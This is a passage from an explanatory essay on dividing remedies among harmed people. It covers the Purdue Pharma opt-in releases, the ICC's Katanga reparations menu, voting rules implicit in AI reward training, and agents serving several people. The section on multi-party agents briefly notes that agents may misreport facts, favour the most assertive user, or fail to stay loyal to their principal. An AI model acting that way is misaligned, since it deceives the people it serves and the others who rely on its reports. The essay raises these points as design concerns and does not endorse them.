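Events have so far favored the majority's position. After another year of mediation, the Sacklers agreed to contribute up to $7 billion, more than before, according to Davis Polk's *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring* (2026), an account by Purdue's lawyers. The new plan took effect on 1 May 2026. Sullivan's *Purdue Opts Into New Release Reality To Win Ch. 11 Plan OK* (2025) reports that claimants now give up their claims against the family only if they opt in. But creditors who keep their claims receive less from the settlement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Purdue Pharma Gets Court Nod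 for Bankruptcy Exit, Sackler Deal*.

Requiring consent therefore did not destroy the deal, but victims waited almost five more years after a court confirmed the first plan in 2021. Michigan Public's *Judge says he'll approve opioid settlement with OxyContin maker Purdue* (2025) reports that lawyers expected people who had prescriptions for at least six months to get about $16,000 each, before legal fees, and those with shorter prescriptions about $8,000. Many claimants had no proof of a prescription and would get nothing.

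Of more than 54,000 injured people who voted on the new plan, only 218 opposed it. But about 139,000 people had active claims, so the vote probably doesn't show what most claimants wanted. Under an opt-in rule, someone who stays silent at least keeps the right to sue.

The case suggests a sensible limit on what a majority of the firm's customers can decide for the rest. The majority might decide how to divide the firm's last 2,000 euros, since a larger share for one customer leaves less for the others. But it should not be able to give up another customer's claim against the company that supplied the agent, which has contributed nothing to the 2,000 euros.

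### A menu for the victims of an attack

The International Criminal Court (ICC) has used both equal payments and a menu. In 2014 it convicted Germain Katanga, a former militia leader, for his part in a 2003 attack on the Congolese village of Bogoro. According to the ICC (2017), the judges examined 341 applications for reparations and accepted 297. They valued the victims' total harm at about $3.75 million but set Katanga's liability at $1 million. Katanga had no money, so the court asked its Trust Fund for Victims to consider paying.

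The judges relied particularly on victims' expressed preferences and needs. Victims had shown an "overwhelming preference" for individual reparations, according to REDRESS's *Reparations for victims of the Bogoro Massacre*. The court awarded each victim a symbolic $250, along with collective support for housing, education, earning an income and psychological care.

*ICC awards $250 each to Congo war crimes victims* reports that people who had lost homes and relatives dismissed the $250 as meaningless. But the payments used only $74,250 of the $1 million, and most of the rest funded assistance that victims could largely choose themselves.

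The Trust Fund for Victims set each person's budget by type of loss. It allotted $3,450 to those who had lost a home and livestock, and $600 to those who had lost only personal belongings. A physical injury or the loss of a relative added $600. Victims could spend their budget on housing, education or a way to earn an income, and could change their minds during the programme. Psychological care was also available and did not count against the budget.

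Their choices varied. In May 2018 a lawyer for the victims said that half had chosen a single kind of help and 10% wanted all three, according to International Justice Monitor's *Most Victims in Katanga Case Opt for Housing or Income Generation Support* (2018). Help earning an income was the most popular, and some victims later used it to open small restaurants, bakeries or carpentry businesses. A majority vote for one kind of help would have given many people something they didn't want.

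Victims in Congo could use their main award only for the kinds of help on the menu, although housing support came as money for building, renovating or buying land. Those who had moved abroad received cash instead, because of budget and security limits. The budgets were small for anyone who needed a new house.

Still, about 81% of the target population answered "rather yes" when University of Edinburgh researchers asked whether the process had led to reparation. The Trust Fund commissioned the evaluation, and it cannot show how satisfied people would have been with cash. The programme was also slow, ending in October 2023, more than 20 years after the attack. In the ICC's *Decision on the conclusion of the reparations proceedings* (2025), the judges noted that nobody had yet assessed how efficiently the programme was administered, and encouraged the court to consider doing so.

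A company could copy the basic arrangement after a large data leak. It could give each person a budget based on how serious their exposure was, let them choose between items such as a new phone number, identity monitoring and cash, and give everyone an explanation without deducting it from their budget.

### Voting rules inside AI systems

Developers already combine people's preferences when they train a model on human judgements, often without explicitly choosing a voting rule. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) survey research on this in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* and show that the usual way of training a single reward model ranks answers by their Borda scores, given unlimited data and a model that can give every answer its own score.

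The Borda count favours options that most people find acceptable over those that some love and others hate. In choosing a repair, a mild apology that nobody minds might therefore score higher than the detailed explanation that harmed people want. Near-copies are also a problem, because language models readily produce many versions of the same answer. If most of the plans in the training data are variations on a quiet fix, their number may affect the scores.

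Some developers first reduce the judgements on each pair of answers to the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, this leads to the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat. In the customers' cycle, each of the three repairs beats one other, so all three tie.

Conitzer and colleagues propose making the voting rule explicit. In one version, several people rank the possible answers to each question, and a chosen rule combines their rankings before training begins. In another, a model learns to predict how different kinds of people would rate an answer, and the developers combine the predictions for a representative sample of the population. A system could also hold a simulated vote each time it chooses an answer.

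An agent could use the last approach to choose a repair. It would write several plans, predict how the designer, the customers and the supplier would rate each one, and apply a published rule. People could then check the rule and argue about its weights. They would still have reason to distrust the predictions, since models have so far been poor at predicting how one person's wishes differ from another's.

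Halpern and colleagues describe another approach, which trains a model to choose at random, with probabilities that no alternative can beat on average. For the customers' cycle, the model would choose the explanation 40% of the time, the money 25% and the quiet fix 35%. If someone proposed any single repair instead, a customer picked at random would be as likely to prefer the model's choice as the proposal.

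Random choice makes sense for a chatbot that answers the same controversial question thousands of times, because it preserves some variety. It is less attractive for a single leak, because the 40 customers would experience only one draw, and those who got their last choice would gain nothing from knowing that the odds had been fair.

Halpern and colleagues also describe work that trains separate reward models for groups with different preferences. This could give harmed people a score of their own instead of averaging their wishes with those of users. Someone would still have to decide which score to use for a particular repair.

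### Agents that serve several people

An agent that receives instructions from several people faces the same conflicts while it works. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that it needs an explicit rule for settling them, because training with one user at a time does not teach it one. Without one, the agent may favour whoever words their request most assertively or appears most often. If the firm used one agent to collect its customers' wishes, a customer who sent ten angry emails might get a better repair than one who lost more but wrote only once.

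Such an agent must also keep each person's secrets from the others it serves. It may need to know that a customer is hiding from a stalker to choose a safe repair, but it must not reveal this when explaining its choice to the other customers.

The customers could instead use separate agents. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) points out that an agent negotiating for someone must stay loyal to that person while talking to someone with other interests. Many tests of agents don't measure this loyalty because the same user gives the instructions and takes part in the conversation. A customer's agent that had learned only to be helpful might accept the firm's first offer.

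Loyal agents can still fail to agree. *MPAC* (2026), which proposes a protocol for coordinating different people's agents, notes that agents serving one person can refer a dispute to that person, but nobody has authority over all the agents when their principals are independent. These agents may also have reasons to misreport facts. The firm and its customers would therefore need to agree beforehand on a rule or an outside decision-maker, and on records that each side could check.

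### Claims that a vote cannot settle

Rankings and valuations record what people want but not what others owe them. The customer who lost 3,000 euros has a claim to that money even if the other 39 would prefer the firm to spend it on a safer agent, because they can waive only their own claims. The designer's refusal to have faulty drawings published under the designer's name likewise carries more weight than a single preference among 41 people.

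Many claims of right are also easier to check than preferences. The customer can prove a loss of 3,000 euros with an invoice, but nobody can easily tell whether an explanation is really worth 200 euros to someone. The firm should therefore use evidence to decide what it owes each person, and use votes or valuations only for the remaining choices.

People may describe every strong preference as a right. If each customer had a right to prevent any public account of the leak, the customers would have nothing left to vote on. Someone with no stake in the outcome, such as a court or a regulator, may have to decide which claims count as rights.

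Rights don't always determine the repair either. The three customers all have valid claims, but the firm has only 2,000 euros, so they still need a rule for dividing it. Rights can also conflict, as when one customer wants the firm's sealed copy of the email erased and another needs it as evidence. If the customers voted, the majority could have that evidence erased, so an independent lawyer could instead hold the copy and release only what a customer needs for a claim.

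Each customer has a right to know which of their own details leaked, so the firm must tell them regardless of how the others vote. Whether the firm should also publish an account of the leak is a matter of preference, so all 40 customers can vote on it. The account must not include the address of the customer who is hiding from a stalker, even if a majority votes to include it.
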